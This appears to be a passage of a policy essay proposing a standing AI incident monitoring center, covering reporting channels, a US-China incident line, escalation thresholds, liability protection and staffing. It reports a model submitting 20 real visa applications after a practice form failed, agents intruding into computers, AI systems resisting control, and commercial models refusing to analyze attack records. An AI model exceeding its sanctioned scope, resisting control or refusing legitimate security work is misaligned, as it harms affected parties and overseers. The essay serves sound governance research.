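The ICC's computers forwarded reports to other agencies before its own staff had finished studying them. A center for AI crises could do the same if it labeled those reports as unchecked. It would send each report first to the organizations in its register that used the same model or had the same software weakness. They would need the model's version, the times and network addresses involved, and the name of someone to call.

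A mistaken warning could drive away a provider's customers and investors. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, so even a rumor about one of its models could have had large financial consequences. The center could limit the damage by sending the provider the details in confidence and allowing it a few hours to correct errors before the center publishes anything. The provider should not be able to extend that time, since early publication probably sped up the investigation in the Hugging Face case.

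Officials in the European exercises preferred to give specific, practical advice to the organizations most at risk rather than issue a broad public warning or stay silent. They debated whether to share threat information only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. A warning about a flaw in common software helps everyone who patches it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw.

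Later, a fuller public account would let people argue about remedies without first arguing about what happened. Hoefer (2026) makes this case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, using an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

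### A channel between rivals

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 would need a supply of reports from each country's companies. Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government has one. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House that month sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has broad power over its technology companies but divides AI supervision among several ministries and agencies. A standing center in each country could collect the reports and give the other government one office to call.

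The two sides would also have to agree on what to report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two analysts who suggested different criteria. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's criterion would have required a call, but Chan's probably would not have.

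Chan's threshold would be easier to agree on, but it would leave the channel unused for long periods. Triolo's would give officials on each side regular practice with small incidents, which matters because they would have to believe one another during a large one. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

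Distrust would remain, but a warning could include facts that the recipient could check. If an American official gave a Chinese counterpart the exact times of an AI agent's intrusion and the network addresses it had used, Chinese engineers could look for them in their own logs. A match would show that the American account was accurate on those points, but not that the agent had acted without orders. Washington might still hesitate to share these details, because they could reveal an unpatched weakness in software that American companies also used.

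Other countries would get nothing from this arrangement. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) points out that Southeast Asian banks, ports and public offices are about to adopt American and Chinese models, while the region's governments are excluded from the talks. A regional center could keep its own register and baseline without permission from either power. It would detect outages fairly well, but it would still need the developers to tell it about quiet intrusions.

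### Thresholds and the people who decide

Without agreed thresholds, participants in the European exercises spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they should have been responding. WHO's delay over Ebola suggests that this problem also occurs in real crises.

A center could use three levels of escalation. At the first, the duty officer would call the provider and a few of its customers. At the second, perhaps triggered by four yellows in one group or any confirmed intrusion by an agent into an essential service, the center would hold a conference call with the provider and the relevant agencies within an hour. At the third, it would alert named officials with power to act, each of whom would need a deputy. The numbers would be guesses at first, and the center should revise them once it had a year of baseline data.

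Someone must have authority to act on a center's warnings. A study of government preparations gives some support to the objection that a center that only describes a crisis is pointless. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated what governments would need in a wide range of imagined AI crises. Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules tried. But mobilizing institutions was rated decisive to the outcome in only 4 percent of the scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed AI system. So coordination often helps, but it rarely ends a crisis by itself. The team had rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and does not put much weight on the exact ranking.

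In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes containing AI accidents with automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If a system deliberately resists control, he wants officials to authorize increasingly severe steps instead, because the system could adapt to a fixed response. The most extreme step, shutting down power supplies, would do terrible harm to the public. His framework starts once somebody has detected and verified the incident, so it would depend on a monitoring center.

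In the RAND exercises, participants could not choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered. Governments could authorize those steps in advance instead of waiting until they know for certain who is responsible.

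*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that one agency both receive incident reports and handle the response. Each developer would name a contact and call the agency on a 24-hour line, and the agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Combining the two jobs would save a step in an emergency, but a company may report sooner if they are separate, as they were at the ICC, because the office it calls cannot order it to switch off its product. To keep its assessments from being ignored, a separate center could have the right to summon the named officials, who would have to record within a fixed time whether they had acted and why.

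### Protection for companies that report

Companies shared Y2K information partly because Congress had limited their liability in 1998. A company's lawyers would probably want more protection for a report that its own AI agent had broken into someone else's computer. The US government has so far sent a mixed message. Jay Clayton, who leads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, said he wanted candid discussion with developers. He also said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

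Both positions are reasonable, but a company's lawyer will pay attention to the second. Countries face the same problem when they report a threat. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many governments restricted travel from southern Africa.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, India's guidelines say that reports to a national AI incident database should carry no threat of penalty. Aviation has used this approach for longer, and international rules call for no-blame investigations of near misses.

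A center could offer limited protection for prompt reports. Courts could not use such a report as evidence against the company that sent it, but the victim could still sue, and investigators could still obtain the underlying records by other means. A company that waited 29 days after documenting an intrusion would lose the protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to report early, when their accounts are incomplete and their lawyers are most worried.

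### Backup lines, staff and cost

The ICC had fax machines and radio in case the telephone and computer networks failed. Internet operators planned to work without a building. Donelan, who organized their volunteer watch, wanted about six people with laptops, spare batteries and mobile phones to take shifts from wherever they were, each with a designated backup. A standing center should have both a room and people who can work outside it.

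The center would also need to prepare for losing its own AI tools, a risk the ICC never had to consider. If its staff used an AI model to sort incoming reports, an outage at the model's provider could stop that work just as the reports began to arrive. Commercial models might also refuse to analyze attack records, as they did for Hugging Face. The center should therefore keep an open-weight model on its own computers and practice working without any AI model.

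In 1999, Senator Bennett objected to the cost of an idle center, and that objection is stronger for an office with no closing date. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes about five people, after allowing for leave and training. Six desks would need about 30, roughly the size of the ICC's core staff. On quiet days, they would have useful work updating the register, measuring the baseline and studying near misses. Senior officials could stay in their own agencies until an alert reached the third level.

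Cyber agencies already have operations rooms, and a separate one would compete with them for the same specialists, so it would be better to put the new desks inside an existing agency. The telecommunications office that took in companies' Y2K reports is a good precedent. While preparing for the rollover, it also began collecting voluntary reports of electronic intrusions, and the government made it the industry's information-sharing center, according to its parent body, the National Communications System.

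But staff at the new desks would have to watch for more than cyberattacks. The agent that filed visa applications used a public form normally, so a security team looking for intruders might have seen nothing wrong. The October practices list other examples, such as unauthorized payments and misuse of physical equipment. Under those practices, developers would voluntarily share incidents with offices at NIST and the NSA, but companies legally required to report cyber incidents would still report them to CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A single phone number for all these reports would help companies that need to act quickly.

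The Super Intelligence Force may settle some of this. It has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents, Hoefer writes. The force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days from 4 October, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. But Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A center designed by a task force would still need a law and a budget to outlast one administration. The ICC had only an executive order behind it, and the White House budget office could dismantle it within months.

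China has started from its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Emergency officials already have procedures for monitoring, warning, rescue and recovery, but they would still need someone who could tell them what an AI agent had done.

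### Exercises that measure the delay

American officials and AI companies held their first joint exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the scenario. Later exercises have covered a wider range of crises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. A RAND series dealt with AI and biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that series suggested.

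These were tabletop discussions, usually among people who had agreed to attend. They are good at revealing gaps, such as the lack of a list of systems to disconnect, but they cannot show whether a message sent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday will reach someone who understands it. The ICC's December exercise tested the actual reporting system and exposed problems early enough to fix some of them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates countries' emergency preparations partly on whether they have an emergency plan, arrangements between agencies, and AI exercises held since 2024. These criteria are sensible, but a country could meet the one for exercises with a single afternoon's drill. A center should also record how long each drill took. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia took nine days to reach the people responsible for AI. A center could send a government agency a similarly realistic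 message, without notice, and time how long it takes to reach the people responsible there.
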